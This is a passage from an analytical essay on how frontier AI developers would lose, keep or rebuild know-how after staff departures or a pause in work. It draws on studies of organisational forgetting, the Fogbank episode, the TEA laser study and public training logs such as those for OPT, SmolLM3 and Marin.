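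The letter probably overstated how many employees would have left. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and it put pressure on the board. Employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis endangered. Still, shared loyalty can lead everyone who knows how to do a task to leave at once, much as a citizenship rule can force them all out.

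If OpenAI's staff had gone to Microsoft, their know-how would have survived and stayed largely in one place. Microsoft already had a large computing cluster and extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology, so it might have built an equivalent system fairly quickly. OpenAI would have kept its model weights but lost most of the people who knew how to train new models.

Some of the leaders did leave later, one or a few at a time. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left in May 2024, and Mira Murati, the technology chief, left that September along with the head of research. OpenAI replaced Sutskever with Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, and went on to release GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. This looks a lot like the internal promotions in the German study. But OpenAI's growth in staff and chips may equally have hidden a real loss, since nobody can observe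 how good GPT-5 would have been if Sutskever had stayed.

### Meta's Llama team and xAI's founders

Meta published the first Llama model in February 2023 in a paper with fourteen authors. Within months, two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-founded the French developer Mistral with Arthur Mensch of Google DeepMind. They brought their experience but left Meta's code and weights behind. The small group released its first model that September, roughly five months after founding the company. The model had about seven billion weights and was far below the frontier, but it was competitive among small models.

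By spring 2025, most of the fourteen authors had left Meta. The company's models didn't get worse straight away. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and a version with 405 billion weights that July, and developers used all three widely. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users, and Meta postponed the largest model in the family.

The departures may have contributed to this through the kind of delayed decline that Jaravel and colleagues describe, but we can't tell from the releases by how much. Hundreds of people had worked on Llama 3, so the first paper's fourteen authors were by then a small part of the effort. Llama 4 also used an architecture that was new for Meta, which switches on only part of the model for each token, and it appeared soon after strong Chinese models had raised expectations.

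Meta then tried to recover by paying researchers to join a new superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, several of the most prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Money can attract experienced people quickly, but they may not stay long enough to become a team.

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left early in 2025. Igor Babuschkin, who had led much of the engineering, left that August to start an investment firm. By mid-February 2026, at least half of the twelve founders had left, two of them in the same week.

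xAI nevertheless released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. Evidence from ordinary start-ups suggests that losing founders should have hurt the company. But xAI had raised billions of dollars and built one of the largest computing clusters in the world, and both could have made up for much of the lost experience. The releases also came before most of the departures, so they are weak evidence of how the later and larger losses affected the company.

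Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, has less money in reserve. Axios reported that in the summer of 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth of its co-founders to leave within a year, and OpenAI reportedly hired her back. Rehiring her gave OpenAI back the know-how it had lost, along with whatever she had learned elsewhere, but a laboratory can't recover an expert's know-how this way if the expert dies.

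### Google in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper left Google for Anthropic in the same week, as Southern reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. In August Jeff Dean, who joined Google in 1999 and helped build the computer network behind its search engine, left to found a company with several other top researchers. Demis Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent, according to The Week's *Google* (2026).

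A model that Google released in the second half of 2026 would have depended heavily on choices made while all four were in their old jobs, so it is too early to tell from Google's products how much the changes set it back. But Shazeer had left once before. He co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI in 2021 and returned to Google in 2024, when Google licensed the company's technology. While he was away, Google released its PaLM models and the first Gemini models.

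Google could clearly build large language models after Noam Shazeer left. Many observers thought it fell behind OpenAI in those years, but its caution about releasing chatbots and its recent merger of two research divisions may also have contributed. Google wanted Shazeer back badly enough to arrange a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The price is a sign that Google expected him to improve its models, and perhaps that it didn't want a rival to have him.

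These departures differed in what know-how Google lost and who gained it. When Shazeer went to OpenAI, a direct competitor, Google lost some of its ability to make the next Gemini, and OpenAI gained someone who knew how Google had made the last one. Dean left on good terms and Alphabet invested in his new company, so Google might keep friendly access to the group, although it would still have to do its own work without them. Jumper is best known for his work in biology, and his move alone is little evidence about Google's ability to train a language model.

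### What carries over to a large AI laboratory

When one well-known researcher leaves, the whole laboratory's output probably falls by less than the 5–8% and 15% declines in the academic studies, which are for a researcher's close collaborators. Neither study found that an entire employer slowed down by that much, and the studies of companies suggest that other staff can take over a good part of the work. A frontier developer has hundreds of technical staff, shared code and the money to promote or hire. OpenAI and xAI kept up steady releases after senior people left, which is consistent with this but can't prove it.

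The averages could badly understate the effect of losing the only person who could do a critical task. Papers and patents are produced separately, so a department that writes 8% fewer papers still has the other 92%. A training run is one large product, and a single missing skill can stop it. Few of the inventors who died can have been the only person able to do such a task, or the studies would have found more damage to their employers.

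The evidence is less reassuring when a group leaves together. The dismissals Waldinger studied at German universities in the 1930s are the nearest thing to a controlled test, because departments lost several scientists at once, and their output stayed low for a long time. An AI company in a free country could recruit more easily than those universities. But if it lost the people who attract other good people, as some of those departments did, its money might attract fewer good recruits than it expected. As Axios noted, frontier developers also hire from the same small pool, so a company that replaces the people it lost can cause a sudden loss at another.

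For the developer, an expert who joins a rival may be a worse loss than one who retires, because the move also strengthens a competitor. The expert's know-how does at least stay in use, which is partly why Poege and colleagues leave job moves out of their definition of a lost collaborator. Earlier research had found that former colleagues often keep sharing knowledge after one of them changes employer. AI companies that guard their training methods can expect less of this sharing, especially from someone who now works for a competitor.

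None of the studies measured the recovery time an AI developer would need to know. Mistral's five months comes from AI, but it describes experienced people starting again with a small model. The company they leave has to rely on its remaining staff and written records.

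## How fast does know-how fade while work is stopped?

When a company stops making something, its staff get out of practice and some leave, so the experience it has built up loses value over time. Economists call this organisational forgetting. It can happen even if no individual forgets anything, because workers who leave take their skills with them. Most of the measurements come from factories and shipyards, which make similar products repeatedly and record the hours each one takes. No frontier AI developer is publicly known to have stopped for a year and restarted, so nobody has measured the rate for AI.

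### The learning curve with forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that an aircraft took less labour to build the more of them the factory had already made. His figures led engineers to a rule of thumb that labour per aircraft falls by 20% each time total past output doubles. Under that rule, an aircraft built ten years ago adds as much to the factory's experience as one built last month. Allowing for forgetting takes two formulas:

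experience next month = r × experience this month + output this month

labour per unit = A × experience^(−b)

r is the share of experience the factory keeps from one month to the next, A sets the scale, and b measures how strongly experience reduces labour. If doubling experience cuts labour by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

Suppose a factory retains 96% of its experience each month and builds four aircraft a month. Its experience settles at 100 units, where the four units it gains each month replace the four it loses. If work then stops for a year, about 61% of the experience is left (0.96^12). The next aircraft needs about 17% more labour than before the stoppage (0.61^(−0.32) ≈ 1.17). After two idle years it needs 37% more, and after five, more than twice as much.

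The factory regains lost experience slowly after restarting. After a year back at four aircraft a month, it has regained only 15 of the 39 units it lost, and each aircraft still takes about 9% more labour than before the stop. Experience also fades if production slows without stopping. If the factory drops to two aircraft a month and stays there, its experience falls towards 50 units and labour per aircraft rises towards 25% above the old level.

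### Estimates from aircraft and shipyards

The figure of 96% comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, which studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied between 4 and 42 a year. The labour needed per aircraft fell until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. It then rose again, although the total number built kept growing.

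An ordinary learning curve can't produce that rise. Benkard tested other explanations, including a strike in 1977 and the cost of changing the pace of production, but they explained little. When he let experience fade by a constant share each month, the model's squared error fell by more than three quarters. He also found that doubling experience cut labour by 35–40%, much more than under the old rule of thumb. With a learning curve that steep, an idle year would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by more than a third.

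Benkard thought staff turnover explained part of the fast forgetting. Lockheed's union contract gave existing workers first claim on better jobs, so one vacancy could set off a chain of moves across as many as ten positions. After layoffs, the company often couldn't get the same people back and had to train new ones.

The other well-known case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. According to the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards' knowledge had decayed by 15–25% a month, and Peter Thompson later estimated 3–6%. But in his own summary of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), which used records from the National Archives to allow for changes in the mix of ships, Thompson concluded that the rate "may well be zero".

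The gap between these estimates matters a lot after a year. The table uses the same learning curve for each, with a 20% saving per doubling.

| Monthly loss | Source of the estimate | Experience left after an idle year | Extra labour for the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Thompson's lower limit | 100% | None |
| 3% | Thompson, as the essay reports him | 69% | 12% |
| 4% | Benkard | 61% | 17% |
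| 6% | Thompson, as the essay reports him | 48% | 27% |
| 15% | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 14% | 87% |
| 25% | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 3% | About 200% |

Researchers disagree partly because learning and forgetting are hard to tell apart when production is steady. Benkard pointed out that the same data could fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. The L-1011 is a better test because Lockheed's output varied so much that the two effects are easier to separate, but it is a single product from a single company.

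New equipment and hasty work may also have distorted the shipyard figures. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose as the yard gained equipment and as quality fell. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop cracks serious enough to endanger its crew. If equipment and haste produced some of the gains, a formula that attributes all the gains to experience will also give the wrong rate of forgetting. Argote, Beckman and Epple themselves found no sign that hiring and firing explained the yards' forgetting, which would be surprising if departures were the main cause. A monthly loss between zero and 6% therefore looks more believable than 15% or more.

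### Fogbank

The learning curve implies that a factory can always make its old product again if it spends enough labour. The United States encountered an exception when it tried to resume production of a secret material, codenamed Fogbank, used in some nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. Production later stopped, and the government dismantled the facilities except for a small pilot plant for test quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme that needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

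The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of the process for making Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

NNSA saw the danger from the start. It planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to look for an easier substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads, then restored some of it in 2004. It shelved the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident of doing so again, although it had warned in its own review of an earlier refurbishment that such reasoning is often wrong.

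In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue" but still missed the September deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was ready a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby. Some sources give $92 million, but that figure counts the $23 million twice.

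The production problem was a missing impurity. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W76's nuclear components. Engineers had rebuilt the process from historical records, but their modern plant made purer Fogbank than the old one. The old purification method had left in an impurity that a later production step depended on, and nobody had documented it or tested for it. Once the engineers understood this, they added the impurity deliberately and monitored the amount.

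The original staff apparently didn't know that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes might not have mentioned it. The staff made good Fogbank because they kept using the same equipment and methods. A veteran brought back from retirement might have helped by insisting on the old way of purifying the ingredients, without being able to say why.

How much of the delay came from lost know-how is less clear. GAO noted that the plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly, and blamed poor management for much of the trouble. NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had met the usual difficulties of starting complex production from scratch, complicated by the loss of experienced staff. The agency had an interest in saying so, and the impurity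 suggests that it had not kept the full recipe. But any new plant would have had some early problems. Fogbank is good evidence that one missing detail can block a product, but we can infer less from it about how long lost know-how takes to recover.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, in a limited sense, if design work stopped for long enough, because designers depend on tacit knowledge that they acquire from more experienced designers. The last experienced designers would have nobody to teach. Anyone who later wanted the weapons would still have the physics and the documents, but would have to repeat some of the original work of invention.

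They drew on the history of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They wrote in The Independent that its physicists at first expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

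An American experiment in the 1960s seems to suggest the opposite. Livermore, the country's other main weapons laboratory, wanted to know whether newcomers could design a nuclear weapon from public information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory gave the task to three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of such weapons. Within about three years they had a design that Livermore considered credible.

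But nobody built their bomb, so the experiment tested the part of the job that Wigner had thought easy and left out most of the engineering that had occupied those thousands of staff. Both findings can be right, since capable newcomers may be able to work out a crude design from public physics while the skill of making a compact, reliable warhead could still be lost.

The writer Jonathan Schell argued that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons can't be erased from the world. In a paper quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, Christopher Ford accepted that this might be true. He added that a country that had given up its weapons could still find it "terribly hard to re-learn" how to design them. Fogbank gives some support to both views, because relearning how to make it took years and produced an unpleasant surprise, but succeeded.

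NNSA also had advantages that a disarmed country might lack, including working laboratories, a surviving pilot plant and a large budget. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. Disarmament would also have to remove the materials and institutions. A lapse in skill alone probably delays rearmament, and the length of the delay depends on how much of the surrounding industry survives.

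### Keeping weapons skills in use

The United States ended underground nuclear tests in 1992 and stopped developing new, untested designs. To maintain its weapons and its designers' skills, it refurbished old warheads with the help of computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to GAO, Livermore also reviews Los Alamos's work on the B61 bomb and the W76 warhead, which gives a second group of specialists regular practice in judging the designs.

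This approach preserved the skills that refurbishment happened to use. When NNSA had no warheads to assemble in 2007 and 2008, part of the $24 million cost of standby went to maintaining the technicians' skills. Other abilities lapsed. NNSA had stopped making a plastic used in the B61 and couldn't produce a satisfactory substitute, so it salvaged the original material from decommissioned bombs. TWZ reported that in 2020 a GAO official told Congress that future warheads would need explosives, including some that NNSA hadn't made at scale since 1993.

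NNSA has since added exercises closer to real development. The Arms Control Association reports that the agency's Stockpile Responsiveness Program has set up projects to run at least two rapid weapon developments at once. Such projects give younger designers a chance to take a weapon from first idea to finished product, which refurbishment rarely does.

The laboratories also look after old records. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores still in the American stockpile and documented its work from 1952 until it closed in 1989. Its papers then went into a vault and were "nearly forgotten", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. They are valuable again because the law now requires NNSA to be able to make 80 cores a year. A Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine (2026) describes both archives and new ways of teaching weapons work, so the laboratory apparently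 doesn't expect documents to be enough.

It's unclear how well this has worked. The most direct check on a designer's judgement would be a full nuclear test, and the United States no longer conducts them.

### What a pause would do to an AI laboratory

If an AI laboratory forgot at Benkard's rate, it would lose 22% of its experience during a six-month halt. If each doubling of experience reduces the labour a project needs by 20%, its next project would need about 8% more labour. That is a small loss compared with a failed four-month training run, so in a short halt, losing the few people who can prevent such a failure is a greater concern for a developer than everyone else getting slightly out of practice.

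An AI laboratory may lose know-how more slowly than an aircraft factory. When Benkard wrote, such losses had been documented in only three industries: aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three are labour-intensive, depend on what individual workers learn, and have fairly high turnover. He noted that companies in more capital-intensive industries, such as chip-making, learn mainly by fine-tuning the production process. Much of AI development is similar. An engineer who finds a better setting saves it in the code, where it will still be after a year's halt.

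Judgement is more likely to fade. Benkard suggested that aircraft workers forget quickly partly because they do some tasks only rarely. Full-size training runs are rare even in normal times, so an engineer who knows how to respond when the loss jumps gets few chances to practise. If a halt allowed small experiments, much as weapons laboratories were allowed to keep working without explosive tests, staff could keep up many of their skills. They would still get no practice with problems that appear only in full-size runs.

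A team that remembers everything may also find that some of its know-how no longer applies. Late in the L-1011 programme, Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the company's experience carried over to it, and that the first one needed about 25% more labour than another aircraft of the old type would have. An AI team that came back after two years might face new chips, new software and a different model architecture, so less of its experience would probably carry over than Lockheed's did.

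The team could also have a problem like the Fogbank impurity. Suppose the old code contained a mistake that happened to remove low-quality text from the training data. If engineers corrected the mistake while rewriting the code for new chips, the next model might be worse for no obvious reason. If they still had machines that could run the old code, they could test both versions on small models and compare the results, which would make the cause easier to find than it was for the Fogbank engineers.

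Better chips and other groups' published methods work in the team's favour. As a rough calculation:

labour after the halt = labour before × effect of forgetting × effect of outside progress

At Benkard's rate of forgetting, a team that stops work for two years needs 1.37 times as much labour as before. If better chips and published research halved the work needed over the same two years, the team would need only 0.69 times as much, even after accounting for forgetting. The halving is an assumption, but OpenAI's retraining of a GPT-4-level model with newer methods suggests that such savings are possible.

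The savings would help the developer less in catching up with a rival that never stopped, because the rival would have them too, along with two more years of practice. They would also shrink if every developer stopped at once, because fewer people would be discovering and publishing better methods, and demand for new AI chips might fall. Meanwhile, staff at every developer would be forgetting what they knew.

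## How much of the know-how can be written down?

The best-known study of this question is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories had been trying to make such a laser when a Canadian defence laboratory announced one in 1970. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and later at five laboratories in North America. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published.

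The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. One of the laboratories they consulted supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory saw that a rival's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his earlier experience.

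Many laboratories needed several visits before their laser worked. They also had to learn from someone who had built one. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never made the laser. An AI company should therefore be careful about whom it asks to train a successor. A manager who has read every report on a training run but did not work on it may be no more help.

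The scientists left some information out of the laser papers on purpose, because they were competing. One told Collins that he gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A company writing for its own staff has much less reason to hold back. Collins also thought his case probably illustrated his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the work was experimental. AI engineers can also copy code exactly, whereas one British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser and never got it to run. And capable people can sometimes do without instructions. For example, a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

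### What a rebuilding team would want

A team that had to rebuild a model without its makers would want at least five kinds of record. Developers are least likely to publish the last three.

| Record | What a new team could do with it | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Know what to aim for | Many developers, in varying detail |
| Runnable pipeline, with the data | Repeat the steps without guessing | Makers of fully open models |
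| Log of the run | See what went wrong, when, and what fixed it | A few, mostly research projects |
| Failed experiments | Avoid paying for the same dead ends | Very few |
| Reasons for decisions | Tell which settings they can safely change | Very few, often from memory afterwards |

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, distinguishes open weights from open source in its account of its 32-billion-weight model. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma 3, but not the training code and data. Marin's own models and Ai2's OLMo models come with weights, code and data. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano falls in between, because the company released a good deal about its training process and data. Interconnects lists more open releases from 2026, including Apertus 1.5, a fully open Swiss model with 70 billion weights, and a smaller model from the chip-maker AMD,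 which published versions from several stages of training.

The leading closed developers must keep their code, settings and logs, since they couldn't resume an interrupted training run without them. The public doesn't know how carefully they record failed experiments and their reasoning, or how much of this they keep because a law requires it. A more complete record would be more useful to a thief, which gives companies one reason to leave things out.

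### Three problems from the training records

For a long time the fullest public record of a training run was for OPT-175B, which Meta trained in late 2021 to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta released its notes and the daily logbook. The logbook runs to 114 pages and covers the work of nine people, according to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the job was running for only 52–59% of that time.

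The logbook also contains reasons that the paper leaves out. Zhang and colleagues state in the method section that they used ReLU, a simple function applied inside each layer of the network. pushpendre notes in *Lessons from OPT logbook* that the team couldn't get a popular alternative to work with the low-precision arithmetic it was using. A successor who knows this can try the alternative again once the arithmetic changes. Someone who has only the paper may spend a week finding out why Meta avoided it, or keep using ReLU for years after the reason no longer applies.

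OPT is now mainly of historical interest, and two accounts from 2025, by Hugging Face and Marin, are better evidence of how people work today. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, describes in *The Smol Training Playbook* how a team trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, on 384 chips for nearly a month. Both teams wrote down their mistakes and how they found the causes.

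Hugging Face's team solved one training problem by remembering an old one. Shortly after launch, it replaced the data loader, the code that feeds text to the chips, because the original was slowing the run. The loss curve then became noisier, although nothing had crashed and the team had used the new loader successfully before. The noise reminded the engineers of a fault from several years earlier, when their code had shuffled documents but not the passages inside a batch. They found that the new loader read each document straight through, so one long, bad file could fill a whole batch. They fixed this by shuffling the passages in advance, which took about an hour. Once someone has written this down, the next team can look it up, provided it recognises the same kind of noise in its own loss curve.

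The next problem appeared in the test scores but not in the loss. After about a trillion tokens of training, the team found that the model scored worse than SmolLM2, an older model, had at the same stage, even though the new model had nearly twice as many weights and better data. The engineers had tested almost every other change, so they suspected tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer between chips, which SmolLM2 hadn't needed. They trained a small model with and without it, and the version with it did worse. The code had given every chip the same random seed, so parts of the model that should have started with different values started with the same ones.

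The team found and fixed the fault within a day and restarted the run. It could do this because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints and a record of what it had already tested. A new team with the same files could have made the same comparison with SmolLM2, but it would first have had to suspect that something was wrong with a model whose loss was falling and whose scores were rising.

Marin's engineers faced a harder case because they received conflicting advice. Their 32-billion-weight model had more jumps in its loss than their eight-billion-weight one. When they posted the loss curve, some outsiders told them the run would fail, while others they trusted, by Marin's account, said privately that it was probably fine. The engineers limited the size of each update and, on a tip from Luca Soldaini, skipped the worst updates. After 80,000 steps, the jumps became unmanageable. The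 engineers rebuilt the memory of past updates kept by the optimizer, the rule that decides how far to move each weight. They then tried a different optimizer, but neither fix worked for long.

The engineers fixed the problem by adding QK-Norm, which rescales certain numbers inside the model before it compares tokens with each other. They kept the existing weights, and the loss was back on track within about ten billion tokens. The OLMo team and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm helped, and Marin had considered using it from the start. But Marin's smaller model had trained well without it, and so had a trial run with 70 billion weights. The engineers blame "some hubris" for the decision to leave it out. They had access to the advice but no reliable way to tell that it applied to their own run.

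According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one full-time engineer kept the training run going for most of the summer, with occasional guidance from a few PhD students. Marin used Google's chips, and the post praises them warmly, but the staffing figure fits Hugging Face's view that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. A stranger working alone with the files might not be able to do the same, because the engineer belonged to an experienced project and could ask for help.

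These runs were also much smaller than those at the frontier. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, by a common estimate, so a model with 32 billion weights trained on 6.4 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about one-eightieth of what Grok-3 needed. Larger runs probably have faults that neither team has encountered.

### Turning judgement into a formula

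Some of what looks like judgement can be written down as a procedure, including how to scale up from small test models to a full-size run. Marin has since written a recipe that gives the training settings for a given computing budget, and used it to train a series of small models. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the project used these models to predict the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights, and stated the prediction in advance. The prediction was right to within 0.2%, although the small models had used 1/300 of the large model's computing power.

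In spring 2026 Marin published a forecast that a model with 129 billion weights, of which 16 billion are active for each token, would reach a loss of 2.252. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model's loss was lower than forecast, so the formula was slightly off. Still, such a formula gives a new team an estimate that an experienced researcher would once have had to supply. It also helps the team detect problems, because a run whose loss drifts well above the forecast probably has a fault.

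### Reproduction as the test

People can't tell what is missing from a set of notes just by reading them, so the practical test is to have someone else try to get the same result. Attempts to copy published models have gone better as more of the records became public.

OPT was an attempt to reproduce GPT-3 from a written description. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-3 but had not released the weights, so Meta's team largely copied the published design and settings and assembled its own training text. Zhang and colleagues found that their model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did worse on three. With examples in the prompt, its average score fell behind GPT-3's. On one reading test they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published scores even by running OpenAI's own model, which suggests that the two teams had set up the test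 differently. If a company loses its staff and nobody recorded exactly how they ran their tests, the new team might not be able to tell whether its model is as good as the lost one.

Others also took a long time to build the missing pieces. Hugging Face helped organise BLOOM, an open counterpart to GPT-3, and says dozens of contributors spent a year on the code, tokenizer and text before and during training. Its later project to copy DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a shortcut. DeepSeek had published R1's weights but not its training data, so the team started by training smaller models on R1's answers, as DeepSeek had done. A developer rebuilding its own model can use the same shortcut only if it still has the old weights.

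GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, shows how much easier the job becomes once people have shared everything. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has reproduced it several times, and his *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) compares his costs with the original's. The 2024 figure comes from Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), and the latest comes from a copy of the project's page, *nanochat*.

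| Date of training | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, OpenAI | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 2 hours | $48 |

Between 2019 and January 2026, the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. Better chips explain part of the drop. Better software, data and training methods also cut the time from 24 hours to two across the three later runs, which all used a single machine with eight H100 chips. The goals differed slightly, because in 2026 Karpathy aimed to beat GPT-2's average on 22 tests rather than reproduce the same model, but that goal is more useful to a company that needs an equivalent system.

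Anyone can now rent a suitable machine, run one script and get a model of about GPT-2's ability. A related contest is similarly well documented. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records by 36 people, who cut the training time of the smallest GPT-2 from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with the changed code and a description. For training models like these, documents have almost entirely replaced contact with the original builders.

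Karpathy's script for reproducing GPT-2 comes close to showing that the know-how can be written down, since it now works for people who have never met him or Alec Radford, the lead author of the GPT-2 paper. But Karpathy had worked at OpenAI and could ask Radford questions, much like the laboratories that got their lasers to work. He thanks Radford for advice and guidance but doesn't say what Radford told him. The papers alone had gaps. For an earlier lesson on the smallest GPT-2, Karpathy combined settings from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, according to a post copied by TechPostsFromX (2024).

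The model is also tiny by current standards. Training GPT-2 now takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training Grok-3 took over two million times as many. METR warns that training at this size probably looks very different from training a model with more than 100 billion weights. Karpathy found that some settings he tuned on small versions were wrong even for slightly larger ones.

### Getting it out of people's heads

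The easiest method is the decision record, a short note that an engineer writes when making a choice. It gives the options, the choice, the reason and, ideally, what would change the engineer's mind. The timing matters because, as Hugging Face observes, every decision in a published report seems obvious in hindsight. Tunstall adds in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Marin gives each experiment a public page when it starts and keeps the failures as well, so the reasons for its decisions don't depend on anyone's memory.

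An exit interview can recover passwords, contacts and half-finished plans from someone who is about to leave, but only if colleagues know what to ask. Several of the scientists Collins studied protected their secrets by answering questions truthfully and volunteering nothing, which worked because visitors didn't know which details mattered. A departing expert who wants to help could leave out such details by accident. The company would probably learn more if the successor did the task while the expert watched and pointed out mistakes.

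That is already a brief apprenticeship, the method with the best support from the laser study. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins traced involved someone working at the other laboratory for a time, and the rest relied on visits and calls. He didn't run a trial that compared methods, so his study doesn't show how long an apprenticeship should last. It does suggest that teaching others can hold up an expert's own work, since one of the laser's inventors said that requests for talks and appearances had halted his development work for a year. If only two people at a laboratory can do a critical task, they can't both be teaching during a full-size run.

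People learning to train AI models also need training runs to practise on. Hugging Face believes that a team training a model every quarter improves much faster than one training a model every year. A large developer could put newcomers in charge of small runs between its major ones, with an expert nearby, so that they learn to read a loss curve and trace a fault.

AI assistants offer a newer way to capture know-how, because engineers now explain much of their reasoning to an assistant as they work. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a prototype that stores this reasoning and lets one employee's assistant search what a colleague's assistant has saved. If Bob solved a login problem three months ago, Alice can get his reasoning without interrupting him. Nobody has to stop and write a report, the step at which many older schemes failed.

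Sundaresan claims to capture only a residue of tacit knowledge, excluding bodily skill and whatever a group knows only as a group. He has shown that the system can work but hasn't measured whether it helps a company. His design keeps each person's notes on their own machine, partly because he suspects that staff will share less if a central server makes everything visible, though the evidence he cites on monitoring is mixed. Colleagues can't reach those notes when the machine is offline, so a company worried about losing people would need an agreement, made before a person leaves, to keep a copy.

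### What still needs a person

Code, data, settings and test procedures are the easiest to preserve, because running them on a machine shows whether they work. Written records also preserve known faults and their fixes well. An experienced team trained on a trillion tokens before noticing Hugging Face's seed error, but anyone who has read the playbook can now check for it in minutes.

A person is needed mainly to recognise that something is wrong and to decide which of several sensible pieces of advice fits the case. Good records make both easier by providing earlier runs to compare with. They help less when the chips, architecture or model size changes, because the curves from those runs may no longer show what is normal.

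A developer could test how complete its records are by asking a competent engineer from another team to rebuild a small model from them while the original staff watch without helping. Each question the engineer wants to ask reveals a gap, and the company can fill most of these gaps while the people who know the answers still work there. The test would miss faults that appear only in larger models. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model trained smoothly with nearly the same recipe that failed at 32 billion parameters, so rebuilding the smaller model would not have exposed the problem.

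## Can AI systems keep the know-how themselves?

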